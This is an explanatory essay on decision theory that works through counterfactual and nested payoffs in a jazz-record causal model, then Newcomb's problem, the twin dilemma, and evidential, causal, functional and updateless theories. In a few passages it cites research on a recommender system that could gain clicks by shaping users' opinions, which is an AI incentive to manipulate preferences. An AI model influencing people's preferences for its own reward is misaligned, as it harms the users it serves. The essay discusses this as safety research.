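# Counterfactual Payoffs in Decision Theory When the Variable Is a Preference

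## What is a counterfactual payoff?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Its standard tool is expected utility. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. For example, an option with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 30% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 0.7. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

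That recipe doesn't specify which probabilities to use in the average. One candidate is the probability of each outcome given the news that the agent takes the option. Another is the probability each outcome would have if the agent took it. The two often agree, but decision theorists have argued for decades about which a rational agent should use when they differ.

A counterfactual payoff is the utility that would result if some variable had a stated value, whatever its actual value. The variable is usually the agent's own act, as when someone asks what she would be earning now if she had taken another job. It can also be a preference. One can ask how a negotiation would have gone if the other side had wanted a quick sale, or how well an assistant would have served a client with different tastes. Some proposals score an agent using the answers to such questions. Preferences are awkward variables,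 though, because decision theory also derives the utility function from them.

### The jazz record

Suppose you may give a friend a jazz record. Four variables describe the case.

- C is the household. C=1 means a jazz household, where jazz is on most evenings, and half of all households are like that.
- A is your act. A=1 means that you give the record, A=0 that you don't.
- T is the friend's taste afterwards. T=1 means that the friend likes jazz.
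- U is the utility: 1 if the friend likes jazz, plus 0.1 if you give the record. The 0.1 stands for whatever is good about the gift apart from its influence on taste, such as the gesture.

You have a habit in these matters. You give records to 80% of jazz households and to 20% of the others. The chance that the friend comes to like jazz depends on both the household and the gift:

| | With the record | Without it |
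|---|---|---|
| Jazz household | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Other household | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. An arrow from C to A, for example, means that the household directly influences whether you give. C has arrows to both A and T, because growing up around jazz makes both the gift and the taste more likely. A has an arrow to T, because the record itself leads some people to like jazz. A and T each have an arrow to U. Most of the difficulties discussed below arise because C is a common cause of A and T.

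The arrows carry no information about how strong an influence is or what form it takes. For that one needs structural equations, one for each variable, with the variable on the left and its causes on the right. The jazz case fits these:

- A = 1 if H is below 0.2 + 0.6C, and 0 otherwise
- T = 1 if R is below 0.2 + 0.4C + 0.2A, and 0 otherwise
- U = T + 0.1A

H and R are independent random background numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. H covers everything besides the household that affects whether you give, such as your mood and bank balance. R is the friend's resistance to jazz. In a jazz household with the record, the bar is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, so 80% of friends have a resistance below it, which matches the table.

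Equations like these, together with the probabilities of the background numbers, make up a structural causal model. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) covers only models without loops, where no variable is among its own causes, because the background numbers then determine the value of every other variable. For example, if the friend lives in a jazz household, H is 0.5 and R is 0.7, then you give the record, the friend likes jazz, and the utility is 1.1.

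### Two jobs for a preference

This model has two preferences. The scoring utility, U = T + 0.1A, ranks outcomes. The other preference is T, the friend's liking for jazz, which is a preference variable. A preference variable is a quantity in the causal model that stands for what someone wants, so it can have causes and effects.

You can tell them apart by changing each in turn. Raising the 0.1 to 0.5 changes only the scores; every household stays as it was, and the friend plays the same records. Changing T changes something in the household while the formula stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because the formula takes the preference variable as an input, but in this story your act changes T, and nothing you do changes the formula.

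One preference is the variable and the other is used to score the result, regardless of whose they are. If you bought the record for yourself instead of your friend, both preferences would be yours. T would be your later taste, and the formula would be the standard by which you now judge the result.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Agent Incentives*, using a model of a system that recommends posts to a user. The user's opinion is an ordinary variable in their graph. The posts influence the opinion, and both influence the number of clicks, which is the system's utility. Because the utility and the opinion are separate variables, one can ask whether the system gains by changing the opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat users' preferences as a part of the environment that is hard, and perhaps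 improper, to score. That concern also applies to the record example, where the scoring utility above awards a full point for a friend who likes jazz. Someone might reasonably object that a friend's taste in music is none of the giver's business.

### Learning that you gave the record

Suppose a mutual acquaintance hears that you gave the record, and knows nothing else about the household. What utility should she expect?

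She should update, or condition, on the news, which gives E[U | A=1], the expectation of U given that A=1. Of every 100 households, 50 are jazz households, and 40 of those get a record. Ten of the other 50 also get one. Jazz households therefore get 40 of the 50 records, so news of a gift raises the probability of a jazz household from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance that the friend likes jazz is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and adding 0.1 for the gift gives an expected utility of 0.82.

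If you learn instead that you did not give a record, the household is probably not a jazz household. Only 10 of the 50 households without a record are jazz households, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28.

By this calculation, giving a record scores 0.54 higher than not giving one. That is the right figure for forecasting, or for measuring how much better things go in households that get records than in those that don't. It combines the record's effects with what the record is evidence of.

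### Deciding the matter by a coin toss

Now suppose you decide by coin toss instead of habit, and give the record if the coin lands heads. The coin has no connection with the household, so a record is no longer evidence of a jazz household.

This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside its usual causes and is written do(A=1). In a structural model, it replaces the equation for A with A=1 and leaves all the other equations alone. On the graph, this deletes the arrow from C to A. The act's causes stay the same, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) likens such suppositions to what the philosopher David Lewis called non-backtracking counterfactuals, in which one does not reason from the supposed event back to its causes.

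Half of the households are jazz households whether or not you give the record. So E[U | do(A=1)] is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.70, and E[U | do(A=0)] is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The difference, 0.30, is how much giving the record improves the outcome on average. A randomised trial on many friends would measure it.

The 0.24 gap comes from the common cause. Under conditioning, the probability of a jazz household is 0.8 given a gift and 0.2 given no gift, a difference of 0.6. Living in a jazz household raises the chance of liking jazz by 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

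In the jazz case, the choice of method changes the size of the margin but giving comes out ahead either way. In an example from Park and Lee, the choice of method reverses the ranking. A physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover on either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one of the settings the example allows, the recorded recovery rate is 37.5% on treatment 1 and zero on treatment 0. Yet 40% would recover if everybody got treatment 0, against 30% if everybody got treatment 1. Treatment 0 has the worse record because the physician gives it only to patients who would not recover on either treatment. Evidential decision theory scores acts by the recorded rates, which come from conditioning, and causal decision theory scores them by the rates under intervention, where everybody gets the same treatment. *Characterising Decision Theories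 with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sets out this difference in detail.

The same two operations apply to the preference variable. Given your habits, the chance that you gave a record is 0.5. Learning that the friend likes jazz raises it to 0.72, so E[U | T=1] = 1 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 1.072. If something instead set the friend's taste directly, without going through the household or the record, the taste would be no evidence about the gift, and E[U | do(T=1)] = 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05. It is far from obvious how anybody could do that. This second value is a counterfactual payoff in which the variable is a preference, because the intervention changes a fact about the friend and leaves the formula for U the same.

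### Looking back at one friend

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what to expect after seeing something, such as what a gift suggests about the friend's taste. Intervention questions are about what would happen if you did something, such as giving the record. Counterfactual questions are about how things would have gone had something been different, given what actually happened. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below it, but *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that higher-level questions do not in general reduce to lower-level ones.

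The word "counterfactual" has two uses here. The payoff under do(A=1) is a counterfactual payoff in the sense defined above, since it is what would result if you gave the record, whatever you actually do. But a question belongs to the counterfactual level when it combines more than one version of events, typically facts about what actually happened and a supposition about an alternative.

Suppose you gave the record, and the friend now likes jazz. Would the friend like jazz if you had not given it? *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for answering this question, and the jazz model is small enough to work through by hand.

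1. Abduction: use what happened to update the background facts. Among friends who got a record and like jazz, eight in nine live in jazz households. In those households the friend's resistance R must be below 0.8, and in the others below 0.4.
2. Action: replace the equation for A by A=0.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the updated background. Without the record the bar drops to 0.6 in jazz households, which three quarters of these friends still clear, and to 0.2 elsewhere, which half of them clear.

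The answer is 8/9 × 3/4 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.72. So the expected payoff without the record is 0.72 for this friend, against an actual payoff of 1.1. For a friend about whom you know nothing, the payoff without the record was 0.40. The difference between 0.72 and 0.40 comes from having watched this particular friend take to jazz, which is evidence of a favourable household and a low resistance. (It also leans on the assumption that a single resistance score governs both cases, which the percentages alone do not establish.)

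The order of the steps matters. If you first set A=0 and then saw that the friend liked jazz, the probability that the friend likes jazz would be 1, because you would be observing the same world in which you had acted. In the counterfactual question, you observe the friend's taste in the actual world and then suppose A=0 in a different one.

### Taking the change of taste out of the score

One way to answer the objection that a friend's taste is none of the giver's business is to score the gift as if the friend's taste were what it would have been without the gift. This keeps the point for a friend who likes jazz but gives you no credit for causing the friend to like it. Deleting T from the scoring utility would also answer the objection, but it would make you indifferent between a friend who enjoys the music in the house and one who is sick of it.

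A nested counterfactual payoff is the payoff of one act with some variable held at the value it would have had under another act. Let T(0) be the taste the friend would have without the record, T(1) the taste with it, and U(a, t) the payoff of act a when taste is t. The payoff with the record, but with the taste the friend would have had without it, is U(1, T(0)). We compute it for a given friend by running the equations with A=0 to find the taste, then running them again with A=1 and that taste in place of the equation for T.

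A friend in a jazz household with a resistance of 0.7 does not like jazz without the record, when the bar is at 0.6, but does with it, when the bar is at 0.8. For this friend, the ordinary payoff is 1.1 for giving and 0 for not giving, while the nested payoff of giving is 0.1. A friend in the same household with a resistance of 0.3 likes jazz either way, so the nested payoff of giving is 1.1. Across everyone, 40% would like jazz without the record, so the average nested payoff of giving is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. Not giving still averages 0.40, so giving is better by 0.10.

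| | Giving | Not giving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Intervening on the act | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Intervening, with taste as it would be without the record | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The 0.10 is the gift's value apart from its influence on taste. The 0.50 is a score, not a forecast, because if you give the record, the friend's taste will still shift and the expected utility is still 0.70.

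This construction comes from the study of mediation, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the 0.10 in such a case the natural direct effect. In one of his examples, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if a new formula got rid of the headaches. To answer this, we suppose that each patient takes the drug along with whatever aspirin that patient would have taken without it. An experiment that fixes everyone's aspirin at the same dose would not answer the question, because patients also take aspirin for other reasons, and in different amounts. American courts have used a similar test for discrimination in hiring, asking whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of another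 race and everything else been equal.

Holding taste at what it would have been is therefore different from holding it at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has an effect if the aspirin is fixed at a positive dose, but none if it is held at the patient's own untreated level, which is zero. The jazz example doesn't show this difference, because the gift is worth 0.1 whatever the friend likes. Suppose instead that the gift earns its 0.1 only if the friend likes jazz. It is then worth 0.1 if we stipulate that every friend likes jazz, and nothing if we stipulate that every friend dislikes it. If we hold taste at what it would be without the record, the gift is worth 0.04 on average, since 40% of friends would like jazz anyway. If we hold taste at what it would be with the record,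 the average is 0.06. The act that determines the held value is called the baseline, and under this scoring the gift's average worth depends on which baseline we choose.

One can also reverse the nesting by withholding the record but giving the friend the taste it would have produced. In the original example, U(0, T(1)) averages 0.60, which is 0.20 more than the average payoff of not giving. This difference isolates the act's influence through the preference. In the recommender model of Everitt and colleagues, the corresponding quantity is the number of clicks a default post would get from a user whose opinions some other post has shaped. They use this kind of comparison to define a control incentive, which an agent has when it could gain utility by influencing a variable.

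The 0.54 consists of 0.24 from what the gift indicates about the household, 0.20 from its effect on the friend's taste, and 0.10 from the gift itself. When utilities are additive, as here, the direct and indirect parts always sum to the effect of the intervention. Under the altered scoring, whether they do depends on how the indirect part is defined. The intervention is then worth 0.26, of which the direct part is 0.04. The indirect part is 0.22 if taste is changed with the record already given, which completes the total, but 0.20 if taste is changed with the record withheld, which leaves 0.02 unaccounted for. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adopts the definition that adds up and mentions the other as equally legitimate.

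A counterfactual payoff is well defined if its definition and the facts of the case, including the equations and background numbers, determine exactly one value. It is identifiable if every model that fits the available evidence and the stated assumptions gives it the same value, and a payoff can be well defined without being identifiable.

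## How do the main decision theories score an act?

Giving the friend the jazz record scores highest whether you condition or intervene. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem in which the highest-scoring act depends on which operation you use. He called it Newcomb's problem, after the physicist who devised it, and decision theorists have tested their formulas on it ever since.

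You stand in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box, which decision theorists call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers has already predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box, and its contents are now fixed.

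| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To keep the sums simple, let a dollar be one unit of utility.

### The act as news

Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by the outcomes you should expect on learning that you do it. In the version that Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, the score is

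V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, here a full box and an empty one. P(S | A) is the probability of a state given the act, and V(A & S) is the value of doing the act in that state. The sum is E[U | A=a] from the jazz example, written out state by state. If you have observed anything relevant, you condition on that too.

Of 100 people who take one box, 99 find the million, so one-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Of 100 people who take both, one gets $1,001,000 and the rest get $1,000, so two-boxing scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing scores higher as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

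EDT needs only observational data, as MacDermott and colleagues note, so you could estimate both numbers without an experiment by watching other people play and averaging each group's payoffs.

### What would happen if you did it

A causal decision theorist agrees that it would be good news to hear that you had taken one box. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and you can't put it there by giving yourself good news. Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an act by what it would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to do this in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Their formula changes only the probability in Jeffrey's:

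U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × V(A & S)

"A □→ S" means "if you did A, S would be the case". So you use the probability that the box would be full if you took one box, instead of the probability that it is full given that you take one box. Your choice has no effect on the contents, so this is the probability p that the box is full. One-boxing scores p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing scores p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

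The result depends on how you interpret "would". Suppose you took both boxes and went home with $1,000. You might say "if I had taken one box, she would have predicted it, and I'd be rich", or you might say "if I had taken one box, it would still have been empty, and I'd have nothing". Gallow observes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many people can hear each sentence as true, and that CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except your choice and whatever that choice influences.

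The score also depends on when you take the probabilities. Once you have updated on having taken one box, "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is there, so its probability is 0.99, the same as Jeffrey's. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* treats this collapse as a problem for the whole debate between EDT and the counterfactual form of CDT. The two formulas can differ only if the causal one uses the probabilities you have before you update on your choice.

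Stalnaker's formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen, which one may doubt if the act is tossing a coin. Lewis wanted a version without that assumption. In 1981 he proposed averaging over what he called dependency hypotheses:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

A dependency hypothesis K is a full account of how the things you care about do and don't depend on what you do now. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, read it as a conjunction of counterfactuals about what each act would lead to. It can also describe the chances that each act would produce. Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. On one, you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the other, you would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The weight P(K) is the same for every act, so choosing an act can't raise the weight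 of a favourable hypothesis.

Brian Skyrms used the same formula but let each K list the factors outside your influence. The 0.70 for giving the jazz record was such an average, with the household as K. You could split the cases further by each friend's resistance to jazz and still get the same figure. Gallow proves more generally that a finer division of the cases makes no difference as long as both divisions settle the chances that each act would produce, and your probabilities match those chances.

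You can't use just any division, though. Suppose you divide Newcomb's problem into "the prediction is right", with probability 0.99, and "the prediction is wrong", with probability 0.01. With these as the Ks, the formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT. This division fails because, with the contents of the box already settled, your choice determines whether the prediction is right.

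Howard Sobel and James Joyce use a method called imaging. They score an act by

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

where W runs over complete possible worlds and Pᴬ is what your probabilities become when you suppose that you do A. Say you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. Your probabilities are then:

| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Take both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

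Conditioning on one-boxing discards the bottom row and doubles the top one, which makes the probability of a full box 0.99. Imaging on one-boxing adds each number in the bottom row to the cell above it, because the box would have had the same contents if you had taken it alone. The probability of a full box is then 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, the same as before. Under imaging, one-boxing scores $500,000 and two-boxing scores $501,000.

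When several things might have happened, imaging can spread a world's probability over more than one other world. Joyce wanted this flexibility because he doubted that there is always a fact even about how likely each outcome would have been. For example, if you had had one more child, there may be no fact about how likely she would have been to become a dentist.

The last causal version uses the intervention from the previous section, E[U | do(A=a)], again conditioned on anything you have observed. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has a variable for your predisposition, with arrows to both your act and the prediction. The intervention deletes the arrow to your act, so the probability of a full box stays at p whichever act you choose, and two-boxing again wins by $1,000. A randomised trial could measure this score too, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that the experimenter would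 have to assign the acts in a way the predictor could not foresee. Otherwise, the predictions would track the assignments.

The four causal formulas give the same score in ordinary cases, and Gallow sets out sufficient conditions for most of these agreements. Stalnaker's sum equals Lewis's average if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and the outcomes, described as an act done in a state, cover everything you care about. Lewis's average equals the imaging score if there is always a fact about the chances each act would produce, imaging follows those chances, and you have no inside information about how chancy events will turn out. The interventionist score should agree with the others when the graph is right about what your act influences, because all four then hold the same things fixed.

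### Setting the procedure instead of the act

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the intervention but apply it to a different variable. In functional decision theory (FDT) you intervene on the output of your decision procedure, given your beliefs and what you have observed:

E[U | do(output of my procedure = a)]

They compare you and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if you imagine the answer being something other than 7336, you should imagine both displays changing. A predictor who is good at working out how you reason has something like a copy of your procedure in her head. If you suppose that the procedure's output is "take one box", the prediction changes along with the act, and the probability of a full box is 0.99. If you suppose that the output is "take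 both", that probability is 0.01. Taking one box therefore scores $990,000, and taking both scores $11,000.

Those are EDT's numbers, but FDT doesn't keep every correlation that EDT keeps. It drops any correlation that doesn't run through the decision procedure, such as one due to a lesion that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT all give the same scores when everything that correlates with your act does so because your act causes it. (The procedure itself is an exception, since it obviously correlates with the act.)

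Unlike CDT's formula, FDT's requires a graph of what would change if a fixed procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for finding such a graph, and MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem.

### One box or two?

The best argument for two-boxing is dominance. Whether the box is full or empty, you get $1,000 more by taking both, so you don't need to know which it is.

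Dominance arguments work only when the states don't depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. This is bad reasoning because studying makes him more likely to pass. Causal decision theorists say that dominance applies in Newcomb's problem because your choice doesn't influence what is in the box.

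Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the prediction does depend on your choice, though not causally. When the causal decision theorist imagines you switching from one box to two, he holds the prediction fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If you instead hold fixed the link between your procedure and the prediction, switching to two boxes makes you poorer. They argue that every theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral way of choosing between theories. That seems right, but it doesn't show that their notion is the better one. A causal decision theorist can say that he holds the prediction fixed because your choice can't change it.

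The best argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers get $990,000 on average, while two-boxers get $11,000. It is usually put to two-boxers as the question "why ain'cha rich?", meaning why they end up with so little if two-boxing is rational.

The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers are poor because she mostly gives them empty boxes, and they did as well as anyone could with an empty box. Among people who got a full box, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who got an empty one. One-boxers are richer on average because they got full boxes more often, much as the physician's treatment 0 had a worse record because of which patients received it.

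Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair. They imagine a predictor who gives money only to people who choose between acts by alphabetical order. Nobody should adopt alphabetical decision theory because of her, since she rewards people for how they decide. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you will decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, however they reach that decision.

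A causal decision theorist can accept much of this. Before the prediction, he should become someone who takes one box, by a binding promise if he can, because that would cause the predictor to fill that box. But he denies that one-boxing is rational once the predictor has gone. Both sides agree about how much money one-boxers and two-boxers make, but they disagree about whether to evaluate an act by comparing people who face the same box or people who reason differently and so face different boxes.

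### When you can see the million

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box if she predicts that, on seeing it there, you would leave the $1,000 in the other. You see the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

On both EDT and CDT, two-boxing scores $1,001,000 and one-boxing scores $1,000,000. You have seen the million, so you condition on its being there, and your choice is then no longer evidence about what is in the box.

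FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 you can see. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as an intervention on the whole decision rule, the mapping from what you observe to what you do, without conditioning on what you have seen. (Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets only the output for the observation you have made, but it gives the same answer here.) A person whose rule is "take one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't" finds the million 99% of the time and averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A person whose rule is to always take both averages $11,000.

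MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it scores rules this way. Both changes are necessary, because if you choose a rule but still condition on having seen the million, the best rule is to take everything.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against EDT as well as CDT. Followers of either theory who had warning of the problem would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the box. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a bad sign when a theory's followers would pay to avoid free information. They also compare the problem to one of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 there. Many people think you should pay, even though you are already safe by then. The two problems have the same structure,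 so it is odd to pay the driver and also take both boxes.

This could mean that people are wrong about the driver, or that they are thinking about gratitude and promises. The case for taking the $1,000 is even simpler than with an opaque box, because you know exactly what you would give up by leaving it and that you would get nothing in return. Any gain from following the FDT rule comes before you look. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that it can be rational to want to become a certain kind of agent and yet irrational to act like one. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for a decision procedure that doesn't recommend replacing itself.

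### Playing against your twin

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, you and your psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you either cooperates or defects. You know that you both reason the same way. If you both cooperate, each of you gets $1,000,000. If you both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

This is the table for Newcomb's problem with different labels. Your twin's choice takes the place of the prediction, as Lewis pointed out in 1979. Under CDT you defect, because you can't influence your twin and defecting leaves you $1,000 better off whatever your twin does. Under EDT and FDT you compare $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, so you cooperate.

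Newcomb's stakes make the evidential case look easier than it often is. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses more typical payoffs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If your twin cooperates with probability p, then under CDT cooperating scores 2p and defecting scores 2p + 1. If your twin makes the same choice as you with probability q, then under EDT cooperating scores 2q and defecting scores 3 − 2q, so EDT favors cooperating only if q is above 75%. In the paper's example of an imperfect twin, who matches you 90% of the time, cooperating scores 1.8 and defecting scores 1.2.

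They also describe two programmers' problems that are easy to confuse. In the first, somebody has already copied a program, and you can edit one copy before it plays the other. You should make it defect, since your edit won't affect the other copy. In the second, you are writing the program that both copies will run, so you should make it cooperate. CDT treats the player's own choice like editing one copy, and FDT treats it like writing the original program.

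MacDermott and colleagues express this as a difference between two kinds of causal model. Both twins run the same source code, which turns into a decision rule separately in each. In a physical model, an intervention on your rule changes what the code turned into in your case and leaves your twin alone. In a logical model, it changes what the code turns into wherever anybody runs it, so your twin's rule changes too. Together with the question of whether to condition on observations, this gives six theories:

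| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act and observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act, physical model; condition on observations | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act, logical model; condition on observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
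| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule, physical model | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule, logical model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The most informative row is updateless CDT, which uses only ordinary physical causation but still favours one box in both of Newcomb's problems. The predictor studied your decision rule, so a different rule would have led her to a different prediction. Your twin never studied your rule, so updateless CDT has you defect. Of the three problems, only the twin might call for logical causation, and even there you can cooperate without it by conditioning instead of intervening. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it gives the same answers in all three problems and doesn't need a theory of logical causation.

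### Is causal decision theory about causes?

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that philosophers have treated two theories as one. Counterfactual decision theory, which he defends, evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if you did it, while causal decision theory "properly so called" evaluates it by what it causes. He thinks the two differ in three kinds of case, and that the counterfactual theory does better.

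In one case of overdetermination, you want a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself. Your throw would cause the result you want, but it would be pointless because the window will break anyway. Hedden grants that every existing version of CDT gives the right advice here, but he objects that this advice doesn't fit the idea that is supposed to motivate CDT, which is to do what causes good results.

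Gallow answers that this was never the idea, apart from some loose wording. He distinguishes one event causing another from one matter influencing another. Your throw would cause the breaking, but whether you throw doesn't influence whether the window breaks. Causation is relevant to blame, so you might well be liable for the window, but CDT uses influence, which is relevant to control.

In cases of constitution, an act is part of what you want and doesn't cause it. Before dinner, you can go for a walk or sit at home. You like walks, and you also hope for cake rather than jello, but the walk won't affect which one you get. Lewis's formula counts the value of the walk, although Hedden suggests that CDT would ignore it because a walk doesn't cause itself. The formula averages the value of the act together with each hypothesis. In Gallow's example, cake and jello are equally likely. Walking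 is worth 4 with cake and 2 with jello, and sitting at home is worth 2 and 0, so walking scores 3 and sitting at home scores 1.

The hardest case involves determinism. Bet A costs $10 and bet B costs $1, and each pays $11 if proposition Q is true. Q says that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. If you take A, Q is almost certainly true and you gain $1. If you take B, Q is false and you lose $1. That makes A look better. But you seem to have no control over the initial state of the universe or the laws, and B leaves you $9 better off than A whether Q is true or false. Hedden concludes that CDT forbids A, while the counterfactual theory recommends it.

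Gallow denies that the dominance argument works here, because nobody can take B while Q is true, so there is no such outcome to compare. Q therefore fails Lewis's requirement that every dependency hypothesis be compatible with every available act. CDT's recommendation depends on what would have been different if you had bet otherwise. If the distant past would have differed in some microscopic way, CDT recommends A. If there would have been a tiny violation of the actual laws, it recommends A only if you already think you are more than 9/11 likely to take it. That advice is strange, but it comes from the counterfactuals, and Hedden's theory gives the same advice when you read them the same way.

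Gallow seems to be right about the history, since Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories in terms of what would happen, and Skyrms accepted a version in those terms. Hedden's preferred formula is Stalnaker's, and he calls his only objection to Joyce terminological. By Gallow's account, one real disagreement remains, over cases where there is no fact about which outcome an act would have. Lewis would then fall back on the chances that the act would produce. Hedden doubts that there would be a fact about those chances either, and in that case one has to use something like imaging.

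## When is the score of an act well defined?

Joyce's child who might have become a dentist is one example of a general problem. Every formula for scoring an act depends on some assumption about the case, and each of the main theories has cases where that assumption is false. In those cases, the formula gives no number, several numbers, or a meaningless number.

### Acts you are certain not to do

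EDT conditions on the act, and a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

If you are certain that you won't do A, both numbers on the right are zero and the ratio is undefined.

Suppose you change your habits and give a jazz record to every household. Not giving one then has probability zero, so E[U | A=0] is undefined. It would be defined if you very occasionally forgot, but its value would depend on which households you forgot. If you only forget jazz households, the expected utility of not giving is 0.6. If you only forget the other households, it is 0.2, and if you are equally likely to forget either kind, it is 0.4. These figures stay the same however rarely you forget, so nothing in the case determines which one to use.

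An evidential decision theorist who is sure that she will follow EDT's advice can't score any act except the recommended one. She can say that one-boxing is worth $990,000, but she can't say what two-boxing is worth, so she can't say that one-boxing is better unless she has some doubt about what she will do.

An intervention is defined even if the act has no chance of happening, so E[U | do(A=0)] is 0.40 whatever your habits are. But in Lewis's version of CDT, as Gallow sets it out, the value of doing A when hypothesis K is true is an average over possible worlds, weighted by their probability given A and K. If you are certain that you won't do A when K is true, those probabilities are undefined, and so is the value, unless A and K already settle everything you care about.

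### No fact about what would happen

Stalnaker's formula works only if, for every available act, there is some outcome that would result from it. Gallow calls this assumption counterfactual determinacy and gives an example of what goes wrong without it.

Suppose somebody is about to toss a coin and offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if it lands heads. If you take the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. Suppose also that nothing settles how the coin would land if you bet. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. You know this, so you give each of them probability zero, and the bet scores 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0. Refusing also scores $0, so the formula permits you to take the bet even though you are certain to lose money if you do.

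The weights here add up to zero instead of one, even if it's true that you would lose either $99 or $100. The formula uses the probability of each half of that statement, and on some accounts of vague language, an either-or statement can be true when neither half is.

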